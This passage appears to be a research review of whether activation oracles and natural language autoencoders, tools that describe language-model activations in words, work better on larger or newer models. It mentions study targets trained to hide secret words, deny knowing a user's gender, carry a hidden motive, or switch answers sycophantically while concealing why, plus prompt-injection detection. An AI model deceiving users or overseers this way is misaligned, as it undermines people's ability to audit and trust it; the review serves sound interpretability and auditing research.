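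Claude Haiku 3.5 scored much higher, at 35%. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size, so we can't plot its accuracy against parameter count. The results don't support a trend across generations either, since Qwen3-8B came out about half a year after Haiku 3.5 and scored lower.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Haiku may have absorbed the invented facts differently during fine-tuning, leaving them easier to find in its activations. Or the difference may come from how the researchers trained the Claude oracle. On Haiku, unlike on the open models, oracles trained on the different mixtures all scored about the same on PersonaQA, so the extra training tasks are unlikely to account for the 35%. We can't tell from this which explanation is right, because the Haiku oracles all shared the same target and the same changes to the training method.

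Haiku's lead also depends on the test. Its oracle did somewhat poorly on the held-out classification tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to their choice of learning rate. Changing that rate sometimes moved the oracle's scores on yes-or-no and open-ended questions in opposite directions. Another equally reasonable rate could have changed how Haiku compared with the open models on either test.

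### Why the secret-keeping scores can't be compared across sizes

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on three sets of models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. At first glance, the results seem to favour the larger model, since the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B scored 59% and the one for Gemma-2-9B scored 21%. But these figures come from different tasks:

| Task | Target model | What the oracle has to find | Accuracy with activations from the full prompt |
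|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma-2-9B-IT | A secret word that the target learned in training | 21% |
| User Gender | Gemma-2-9B-IT | The user's gender, which the target learned in training and denies knowing | 97% |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama-3.3-70B | An instruction that the target received in coded form | 59% |

The smaller model has both the lowest and the highest score, so the differences reflect the tasks. Taboo requires one particular word out of a whole vocabulary, while the gender task offers two options, so a guess would be right half the time.

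In the side-constraint task, the target model receives an instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and has learned to decode and follow the instruction without revealing it. The secret is therefore present in the input in encoded form, whereas the Taboo word exists only in the model's weights. On this task, GPT-4.1 also extracts the relevant phrase from the oracle's answers before scoring.

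Comparing each result with other methods on the same task is more informative, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The best earlier method that uses the target's internals got 4% on Taboo and 52% on the side constraint, so the oracle led by 17 points on Taboo with the 9B model and by 7 points on the side constraint with the 70B model. The lead may be smaller in the second case because the earlier methods suit one task better than the other, rather than because oracles lose their advantage as models grow.

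A proper test would involve training Taboo models at several sizes in one family and giving each a matched oracle. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar game on Qwen3-8B when they studied the effect of training data, but that model is about the same size as Gemma-2-9B and comes from a different family.

The choice of activations can change a Taboo score as much as one might hope a larger model would. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts scored 4.4% when given the activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the one at the start of the assistant's turn. On most of the other tests, activations from the whole prompt worked better.

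### How much depends on data and training methods

Experiments that keep the target model fixed give clearer results. For twelve combinations of a model and a test, Karvonen and colleagues compared four stages of training: no training, questions about system prompts only, those questions plus classification, and the full mixture, which adds word prediction. The full mixture did best in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

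Each stage added more examples as well as a new kind of task. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained three oracles for Qwen3-8B. The first learned from 400,000 questions about system prompts and classification. The second also had 400,000 examples, but 60% were word-prediction exercises. It did better than the first on most measures even though it had fewer questions with labelled answers, which suggests that variety helps when the number of examples stays the same. The third had the full million examples and did best overall, so more examples help too.

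Training on additional tasks helped some models more than others. On the secret-keeping tasks with Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on system prompts already came within the margin of error of the best earlier methods that use model internals. With Qwen3-8B, the same narrow training did poorly on PersonaQA and the Taboo-style game, and adding tasks brought large gains. A comparison across model sizes could therefore rank the models differently depending on the training mixture.

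Narrow training also made the results more sensitive to the learning rate. For Gemma, the oracle trained only on system prompts scored 91% on the gender task with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Scores varied much less when the oracle was trained on the full mixture. The Llama size comparison in LatentQA should therefore be read with caution, because it used the narrower data and the same training procedure at every size. A learning rate that suited the 8B model but not the 1B model could explain part of the gap between them.

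Bauer and colleagues show that better methods can raise scores even when the target model stays the same. They used Qwen3-8B as the target throughout, trained every oracle on 50 million tokens, and evaluated the oracles on AObench, their collection of 11 tests. These include detecting whether the target is about to revise its reasoning and predicting the answer it would give if interrupted. The overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 with the original method to 0.435 with all their changes.

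Replacing the LatentQA questions gave the largest single improvement, raising the score to 0.310 on its own. Bauer and colleagues argue that those questions are often about details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, which trains the oracle to guess or be vague. To create new questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) from the target model. Claude split it in two and wrote a question about the second part, and the oracle has to answer that question using activations from the first part. They told Claude to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered from its activations.

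Other changes helped less. Having the oracle predict words from the target's own reasoning instead of web text raised the original score to 0.274. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 added 0.025, and using activations from five neighbouring layers raised the score further. Doubling the strength of the inserted activations had a small effect.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, despite the large rise in the score. They call the gains in usability substantial. The new oracle invents fewer details (its score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%) and gives more specific answers (its chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205). They also caution that the language models that grade many of the answers are unreliable.

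Some gains require no retraining. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. On Taboo, single answers from the oracle were 46.6% accurate. When the researchers sampled ten answers per case and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

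All this makes it risky to infer a trend from oracles published at different times. An oracle for a 2026 model might outscore one for a 2024 model just because it used better questions, a better layer or more activations per question. To isolate the effect of the model, researchers would have to retrain the older oracle with the newer method and choose the layer and learning rate separately for each model.

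Bauer and colleagues also found a possible limit to what a stronger verbalizer can add. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks about chains of thought, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, even though a linear probe is far simpler than an 8-billion-parameter language model. The information in the activations, or how directly the target encodes it, may therefore limit performance on those tasks. If so, a larger verbalizer reading the same activations would gain little, and any improvement with scale would have to come from the target.

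## Do verbalizers trained by reconstruction do better on larger and newer models?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't improve steadily with the size or generation of the model they interpret. Among three Claude models, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rebuilt activations least accurately but scored highest on four of five tests. Among open models, the NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did about equally well at describing mathematical reasoning, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse. Llama's NLA did worst of the three at finding a secret word. These models differ in much more than size, and longer training can raise an NLA's score on one test while lowering it on another.

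### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target, and neither works without further training. The verbalizer, for example, has never been trained to take an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both halves on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a history of Korea that breaks off in the middle of "Joseon", the list includes the need to complete the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This warm start typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

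Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps, shown here as the researchers ran them for open models:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes several descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the squared distance between this vector and the activation is the error.
3. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest errors.
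4. The reconstructor adjusts its own weights to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

A toy example shows how the errors become an FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1, so take a model with just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second. Each squared error is then 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and

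$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.08}{0.5} = 0.84$$

The FVE depends on how spread out the activations are. In a model whose activations have an average squared distance of only 0.2 from their mean, the same error of 0.08 would give an FVE of 0.6. Two NLAs can therefore have the same error but different FVEs, which is a problem for ranking models by FVE.

FVE also depends on training time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that it grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps adds about the same amount. Their finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. If one NLA has a lower FVE than another, the reason may be that it was trained for fewer steps.

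A high FVE doesn't guarantee a readable description either. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising, presumably because the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

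### The three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All three NLAs used the same training data and took activations from two-thirds of the way through the target model's layers. But the researchers chose the number of training steps, the compute per step and the other settings separately for each model, based on what was practical, so this isn't a controlled comparison across scale.

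The five tests measure whether a grader can learn a known fact from the NLA's description. In one, the target has processed about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square either always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the description should reveal which.

The two Haiku models had similar FVE curves even though Haiku 4.5 is about a year newer. Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training, yet its NLA did best on four of the five tests. Scores on all the tests rose along with FVE within each training run, but higher FVE did not consistently go with higher scores across models.

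The Opus result gives some reason to hope that verbalizers will keep up with frontier models, but it has several possible causes. Both the target and the verbalizer changed, and the verbalizer may just write descriptions that are easier for a grader to use. Different training settings could also explain the gap. Likewise, the lower FVE may reflect a shorter training run or a model whose activations are harder to put into words.

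### How a worse reconstruction can give better answers

FVE counts all variation in the activations equally, while a test covers only a few facts. Suppose a user's occupation accounts for 1% of the variation. One NLA reaches an FVE of 0.75 by describing grammar, genre and likely next words, but omits the occupation. Another mentions the occupation but reaches only 0.65. The second NLA will score higher on a test about occupations.

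The warm start also contributes a lot to the scores. On a classification test, the Opus NLA scored 83% after the warm start and 86% after reinforcement learning, the long stage of training that raises the FVE. A more capable model might therefore do well simply because it learned more from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons for the small gain, such as a noisy test or information missing from the chosen activation.

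Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* raises further doubts about FVE, using a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range of the finished Claude NLAs, so an NLA could reach a respectable FVE by repeating those tokens. One of their NLA variants, which received activations from 12 neighbouring positions, wrote descriptions that copied runs of 11.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, but its scores on most tests hardly changed.

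Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training even as the FVE rises. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, the Opus NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy. Training to reduce reconstruction error therefore only weakly favors accurate claims.

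One experiment suggests that Opus's lower FVE could matter in practice. When Claude writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the NLA's description at the line break mentions "rabbit", the rhyme the model is planning. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse and had the reconstructor turn it into a new activation. Replacing the original activation with this one consistently changed Haiku 3.5's ending to "mouse" but had no effect on Opus 4.6. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions worked on Opus only about half the time. The comparison favours Haiku, because its NLA used a layer at which earlier research had located the planning. In Opus, the plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens.

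### Mathematical reasoning in three open models

Open models allow closer checks. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kitft's *NLA Models* lists NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The NLA for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, looks strong when judged by FVE. Its model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reports 0.752 on a mixture of web text and chats, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for the much larger Gemma-3-27B reached 0.71.

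A study from June 2026 reversed this order. It tested whether NLAs could reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B about 900 competition problems for school students and told them to answer immediately. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and repeated the problem five times, which helped the models slightly. The NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer. It received neither the problem nor the model's answer.

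Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each description revealed the model's output, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning or a specific mistake. In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant numbers.

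Such cases were rare. Gemma solved only 15% of all the problems and Llama 18%, so the most informative results come from the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45.

| What the description contains | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| **When the model was right (45 problems)** | | |
| Mentions the output | 84% | 78% |
| Singles out the output | 42% | 44% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 60% |
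| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 16% |
| **When the model was wrong (78 problems)** | | |
| Mentions the output | 47% | 38% |
| Singles out the output | 0% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 14% | 21% |

Gemma and Llama perform about equally well. The difference between 42% and 44% in singling out correct outputs is one problem. Llama has more than twice as many parameters, so some other difference between the models or their NLAs must have offset any benefit from size. Qwen's descriptions were nearly useless. On a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup you can buy for a dollar, its NLA described boxes of books and dividing 24 by 5. Gemma's NLA came closer, describing a dollar divided by 25 cents.

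The reconstructions help explain Qwen's failure. The researchers compared each NLA's error with the error of always guessing the average direction of the activations at this position across the maths problems. Qwen's NLA did worse than this constant guess. This is a much harder test than the usual FVE because all the activations come from the same point in very similar prompts. In the units of the toy example, suppose activations from varied text have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and an NLA has an error of 0.125. Its FVE is 0.75. If the average squared distance is only 0.1 for activations from maths problems, the same error gives an FVE of −0.25. An NLA can therefore capture what kind of text the model is processing but miss what distinguishes one problem from the next.

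When the researchers changed only the price in the soup problem, all three NLAs did worse than the average for that problem, and the largest model again didn't do best. Gemma's reconstructions still clearly reflected the price changes, Llama's reflected them weakly, and Qwen's apparently didn't reflect them at all.

### Could the reasoning be invented?

A description that mentions the right formula doesn't prove that the model used it. A verbalizer might recover the gist of the problem from the activation, guess the answer and make up plausible steps.

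To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statement and ten examples of real descriptions, without the activations. They then passed the fakes to each NLA's reconstructor. A single fake usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten was as good. Judged by reconstruction error, the real descriptions therefore contain no information that Sonnet couldn't guess within ten attempts. Reconstruction error can't rule out that the NLAs invent the reasoning they describe, though this result doesn't show that they do.

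One striking case was just as ambiguous. Asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest, which would explain the mistake. When the researchers edited this idea out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it gave the correct answer. But Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the same mistake without seeing the description. On 65 problems that seemed suitable for such corrections, steering fixed 11 answers with a vector made for that problem and 10 with a vector from another problem. In many cases, merely disturbing Gemma's activation seems to have been enough.

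An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B did somewhat better than the NLAs on several of the measures, even though its target model was smaller. It also showed the clearest signs of making things up. When given activations from the problem text, it produced convincing solutions just as often when Qwen had got the answer badly wrong. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* reports a similar problem with a separate method that, like an NLA, trains a verbalizer by reconstruction. That verbalizer's outputs are "usually guesses about the context" around an activation rather than good descriptions of the activation itself.

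The target models also limit what any verbalizer could find. The activations came from about two-thirds of the way through each model, where the model may not yet have computed the answer. In a small experiment with Gemma, a linear probe on the last layer predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time, but a probe on the NLA's layer did no better than always guessing "1". Gemma and Llama might therefore have tied because neither does much reasoning by that layer that a verbalizer could report. A more capable model that solved more of these problems internally would be a more demanding test.

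### Secret words in four open models

The secret-word test avoids much of this difficulty because the answer isn't in the prompt. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned copies of all four open models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied the original models' NLAs to every token of the transcripts. This transfer is reasonable because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target.

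The same study tests the NLA on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a text such as a film review. Here a description counts as relevant if it indicates an embedded instruction. The last column gives the share of relevant descriptions at tokens inside the attacker's text and elsewhere in the user's message.

| Target model | Names the model's secret word (95% interval) | Names another copy's word | Indicates an injected instruction: inside / outside |
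|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% (17.0–22.7) | 1.92% | 34.3% / 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% (22.1–29.5) | 0.15% | 22.3% / 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% (22.7–31.0) | 0.02% | 24.4% / 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% (12.0–16.7) | 0.15% | 23.3% / 0.6% |

The two Gemma models score highest on secret words, and Llama, the largest model, scores lowest. This isn't good evidence that size hurts, because the percentages depend on how many tokens a transcript has. Each model had 96 transcripts, which averaged about 89 tokens for Llama and 55 for Gemma-3-12B. Most of Llama's deficit disappears when we count per transcript. The secret word appears in roughly 15 descriptions per transcript for Qwen, 14 for the smaller Gemma, 15 for the larger Gemma and 13 for Llama. The order changes again if we count only the chat template and the user's message, where Qwen drops to 12.2%, below Llama's 13.5%.

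The choice of word affects the result about as much as the choice of model. Gemma-3-27B's NLA named "snow" at 34.3% of positions and "ship" at 19.4%. With only three words per model, a different selection could easily have changed the ranking.

The NLAs differ more clearly in their wrong guesses. Qwen's NLA named a word that belonged to another copy at nearly 2% of positions, about one wrong word for every ten right ones. Gemma-3-27B's NLA did so at one of 5,531 positions. Qwen, the 7B model, has the noisiest NLA here, as it did in mathematics, and the other three are far more precise. This would fit a threshold between 7 and 12 billion parameters, but Qwen is also the only model of its family in the comparison, so the difference could come from family rather than size.

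The result reverses on the prompt injection test, where Qwen's NLA detected the attacker's instruction more often than any other NLA, though with more false alarms than the NLAs of the two largest models. The text in this test contains the instruction, so an NLA can do well by repeating or paraphrasing nearby words, and a small model's NLA may be adequate for that.

### Size and generation within a family

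The two Gemma models, 12B and 27B, offer the cleanest comparison of sizes because they belong to the same release and their NLAs take activations from about the same relative depth. The larger model's NLA named the secret word at 26.8% of positions and the smaller one's at 25.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger model's NLA was also less prone to false alarms in both tests. But when Torrielli and colleagues counted descriptions that named a prompt-injection attack, they found 181 for the 12B model and 5 for the 27B model, out of about 108,000 positions each. More than doubling the number of parameters seems to have made the descriptions more selective without making them reveal more.

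*SAEVerbalizer*, a different kind of verbalizer, shows a clearer benefit from size. It describes the separate features that a sparse autoencoder finds and learns from labelled examples instead of reconstruction. At the earliest layer tested in each model, with 12,000 examples per model, accuracy on three measures ranged from 15% to 33% for Gemma-3-1B and from 33% to 52% for Gemma-3-4B. Doubling the number of examples raised the larger model's scores by 4 to 5 points and left the smaller model's about the same on average. These verbalizers were much smaller than the two Gemma NLAs, so the gains may level off before 12 billion parameters. A method that has correct answers to learn from may also be easier to scale.

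For newer generations of open models, there is little evidence beyond FVE. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps of reinforcement learning. Gemma-3-27B, an older model of the same size, reached 0.71, but the Qwen3.6 run had a much better warm start (0.53 against 0.38) and used different training code. Qwen2.5-7B had an FVE of 0.752 even though its descriptions of mathematics were useless, so the higher FVE for Qwen3.6 is weak evidence about whether the newer model is easier to interpret.

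### What happens as training continues

If every score rose with training, researchers could at least treat a short training run as a handicap and expect the true score to be higher. Bazzani and Mossing show that this doesn't work. They followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, covering four versions of the method with three random seeds each, over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. All the tests improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations. After that, they diverged:

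- Recovery of secret words and detection of concepts injected into the activations kept improving for most of the run.
- The NLA got worse at naming a plausible method for a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written.
- There was no further progress on the age of a blog's author or on whether a misleading hint had influenced the target's answer.

The reconstructions kept improving throughout training. If training an NLA for a large model stopped early because of cost, that NLA could therefore look better at mathematics, and worse at secret words, than a small model's NLA that trained for longer.

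Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask whether the black squares mark the right answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing's hint test instead concerns the target's behaviour, since they ask whether it would have answered differently without the misleading square. Steady gains on questions about the text may not carry over to questions about behaviour, which auditors often care about more.

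More reinforcement learning didn't always improve the verbalizer, even for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took versions of it from four stages of NLA training and fine-tuned each to answer questions. All four did better than a verbalizer with no NLA training, but the version from right after the warm start sometimes beat those with more training.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for the scores that stall or fall, and they have different consequences for larger models. First, the information may be missing from the activations, as they suspect for the effect of hints. A better verbalizer wouldn't help then, though a new target model might represent more. Second, the information may be present but of little use for reconstruction, so the NLA replaces it with other details as training goes on. This could explain the decline in mathematics, and it could get worse with scale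 if larger NLAs are better at optimizing the same objective. Third, the information may be useful for reconstruction, but the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it, which fits the secret-word results. More training or a stronger verbalizer should reliably help only in this third case.

Changes to the method can also recover information that the standard NLA misses. For six of the secret words, the standard NLA did better with activations from an early layer than with those from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, which made it more sensitive to these words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the choice of layer also mattered for a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint described the motive, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the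 way through mentioned only individual habits resulting from it. All the comparisons between models in this section use a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and the best layer may well differ between models.

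## Could scores rise without better reading of the activations?

Yes, a verbalizer's score can rise because it recovers more of the input text, knows more about the world or guesses better from the question, and a more capable model is likely to be better at all three. On six kinds of factual question previously used to test verbalizers, a model that saw only the text did as well as the best verbalizer. In a 2026 study of everyday model behaviour, activation oracles and NLAs did not help an agent that could already read the transcript. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verbalizer reads activations better unless its advantage over using the text alone also grows, and that advantage can shrink for reasons unrelated to the verbalizer.

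### How a verbalizer can be right without learning anything new

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information that is accessible only by inspecting a model's internal states, not by prompting it. The input text isn't privileged, because an auditor can usually read it.

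Suppose a target model is about to revise its reasoning, and the verbalizer reports that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic. If the words "modular arithmetic" occur just before the activation, the verbalizer may have recovered them and added a plausible remark about doubt. This would be text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activation and answering by reasoning from that text. Activation oracles are trained extensively in this, since most of their training examples involve supplying nearby words.

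A verbalizer can also answer from its own knowledge, or from the question alone. If the question is about someone's favourite sport, "football" will be right fairly often whatever the activation contains. Each of these shortcuts needs a different control:

| Shortcut | Why it may work better in larger models | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text inversion | They draw better conclusions from a recovered text | Give the text to an equally capable model |
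| The verbalizer's own knowledge | They store more facts | Teach the target facts that the verbalizer doesn't know |
| Guessing from the question | They have a better sense of which answers are likely | Ask the same question without activations |

### Questions that the text alone can answer

Pan and colleagues compared their LatentQA decoder with Patchscopes on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues used the same kinds of fact to test decoders they trained for two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. As a baseline, they gave the original models the text and the question but no activations. For Llama, the decoder and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68%, the decoder 61%, and Patchscopes 27%.

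The decoder never saw the text, so it must have used the activations. But it may have recovered only the name of the country or athlete and supplied the rest from its own memory. These questions can't show whether it also recovered anything the target had added.

To test whether text inversion could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the rebuilt texts and also averaged 64%, although those texts contained errors.

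A larger verbalizer would probably do better on these questions simply because it knows more currencies and constellations. The usual scoring rule for Patchscopes could also favor larger models, because it allows one attempt per insertion layer and larger models have more layers. When Li and colleagues used only one source layer and one insertion layer, the Llama average fell from 38% to about 10%.

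### When the target knows something the verbalizer doesn't

Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA, the test with invented biographies, to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. They fine-tuned Llama targets on three versions of the biographies and applied a LatentQA decoder that had not seen any of them. The text-only scores are in brackets.

| Biographies | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
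|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the person's name | 19% (13%) | 1% (0%) | 33% (9%) | 29% (22%) | 42% (11%) |
| Details shuffled between people | 3% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 6% (2%) | 8% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Names and details both made up | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The decoder was mostly guessing the biographical details from the names. On the first version, it appeared to read them from the target's activations, but shuffling the details removed most of its success and left it at roughly the level of blind guessing. When it received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones.

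Even the decoder's lead over the text-only model on the first version is partly due to format. Answers had to appear within 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to be wordy, while LatentQA training had taught the decoder to be brief.

The decoder can score zero, as in the last row, even when the activations contain some information about the answer. On an extended set of made-up biographies, with more people (200) but fewer possible answers per question (up to ten), a linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for chance. The decoder still scored zero, even after Li and colleagues first trained it on biographies from the same made-up world. The probe had the easier task, because it chose from a list while the decoder had to produce the right word.

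The activation oracles' later scores on shuffled biographies, about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, suggest that verbalizers can partly overcome this problem. The choice of version matters a lot when comparing model sizes, because a larger verbalizer knows more about which names go with which countries and foods. It could therefore improve on the unshuffled biographies without improving on the shuffled ones.

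### Public oracles on safety-relevant tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes tests of the public oracles for Qwen3 models on problems that an auditor might care about. In three of the tasks, text inversion couldn't help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all three:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target had written any of it. It kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.
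- **Missing information.** The target received either a complete problem or one that lacked a key fact. The researchers took activations from phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 comparisons.
- **Sycophancy.** The target switched its answer to suit a user's preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.

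The oracle did better at explaining why a target was about to backtrack, but much of this success probably came from text inversion. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific, but only about half of these remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. The researchers also edited the target's earlier reasoning to change why it backtracked, while keeping the words at the chosen activations the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

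The researchers also asked oracles about topics that Qwen3 models censor, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. On some prompts, the oracle's answers revealed more without the activations than with them. The oracle had learned the facts in its own pretraining, and oracle training had apparently made it less likely to withhold them. An auditor who tested the oracle only with activations might have concluded that it had extracted hidden knowledge from the target model.

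The oracle also had a success that the text can't explain. It detected a "pirate" vector that the researchers had added to the target's activations, even though the vector was too weak for a model reading the output to notice any change.

### Scoring artefacts

Bauer and colleagues reply that the poor result on sycophancy is largely due to the scoring method. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation contains. On a balanced test, an oracle that always answers "No" is right half the time, even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" is correct.

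They therefore recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the oracle gives "Yes" a higher score in a random sycophantic case than in a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An oracle that gave "Yes" a probability of 30% in every sycophantic case and 10% in every ordinary one would always answer "No", so its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUC would be 1. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

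This correction is fair, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The critics had also calculated an AUC for sycophancy, which was only 0.60 when the oracle received activations from the target's whole reply. They used a larger Qwen3 model, and their sample of just ten cases of each kind gives a standard error of about 0.13, so the two results may not conflict. An AUC of 0.83 doesn't rule out text inversion either, because a target that argues for the user's preferred answer may write a different kind of argument.

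The same artefact could produce a false trend. If the oracle's scores follow a bell curve in each group, an AUC of 0.83 allows an accuracy of about 75% with the best cut-off. A newer verbalizer without the bias towards answering "No" could therefore score 75% where the older one scored 50%, even if it separated the cases no better.

For backtracking, Bauer and colleagues found evidence of a real gain over text. With the last 50 activations, the original oracle explained the coming revision better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. With about 20 activations, the two performed equally well. But the oracle had special training and Qwen3-8B didn't. A better control would be a copy of the model trained the same way but on text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the copy performed about as well as the oracle, although they don't consider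 the result strong evidence.

If this held up, such an oracle would be no better for monitoring than a trained reader of the transcript. It could still show which activation contains a piece of information, or help audit a fine-tuned model whose internals differ from the reader's.

### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

NLAs have a related problem. Their training rewards a description when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description is true. Two papers from October 2026 argue that this favours text that identifies an activation over text that explains it.

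Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the argument with an invented description, which says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the claim about the model's decision could be true, false or absent with little effect on the reconstruction. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

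They offer no new experiment, but they note that in the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, deleting false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. This suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that truth matters mainly because true claims tend to be closer. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no evidence on claims about what the model intends or believes.

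One objection is that editing a description can change a model's behaviour, as when replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the end of a couplet. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence, but they say it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They suggest routinely editing the explanatory part of a description, steering the model with the resulting difference, and checking whether it behaves as the explanation predicts.

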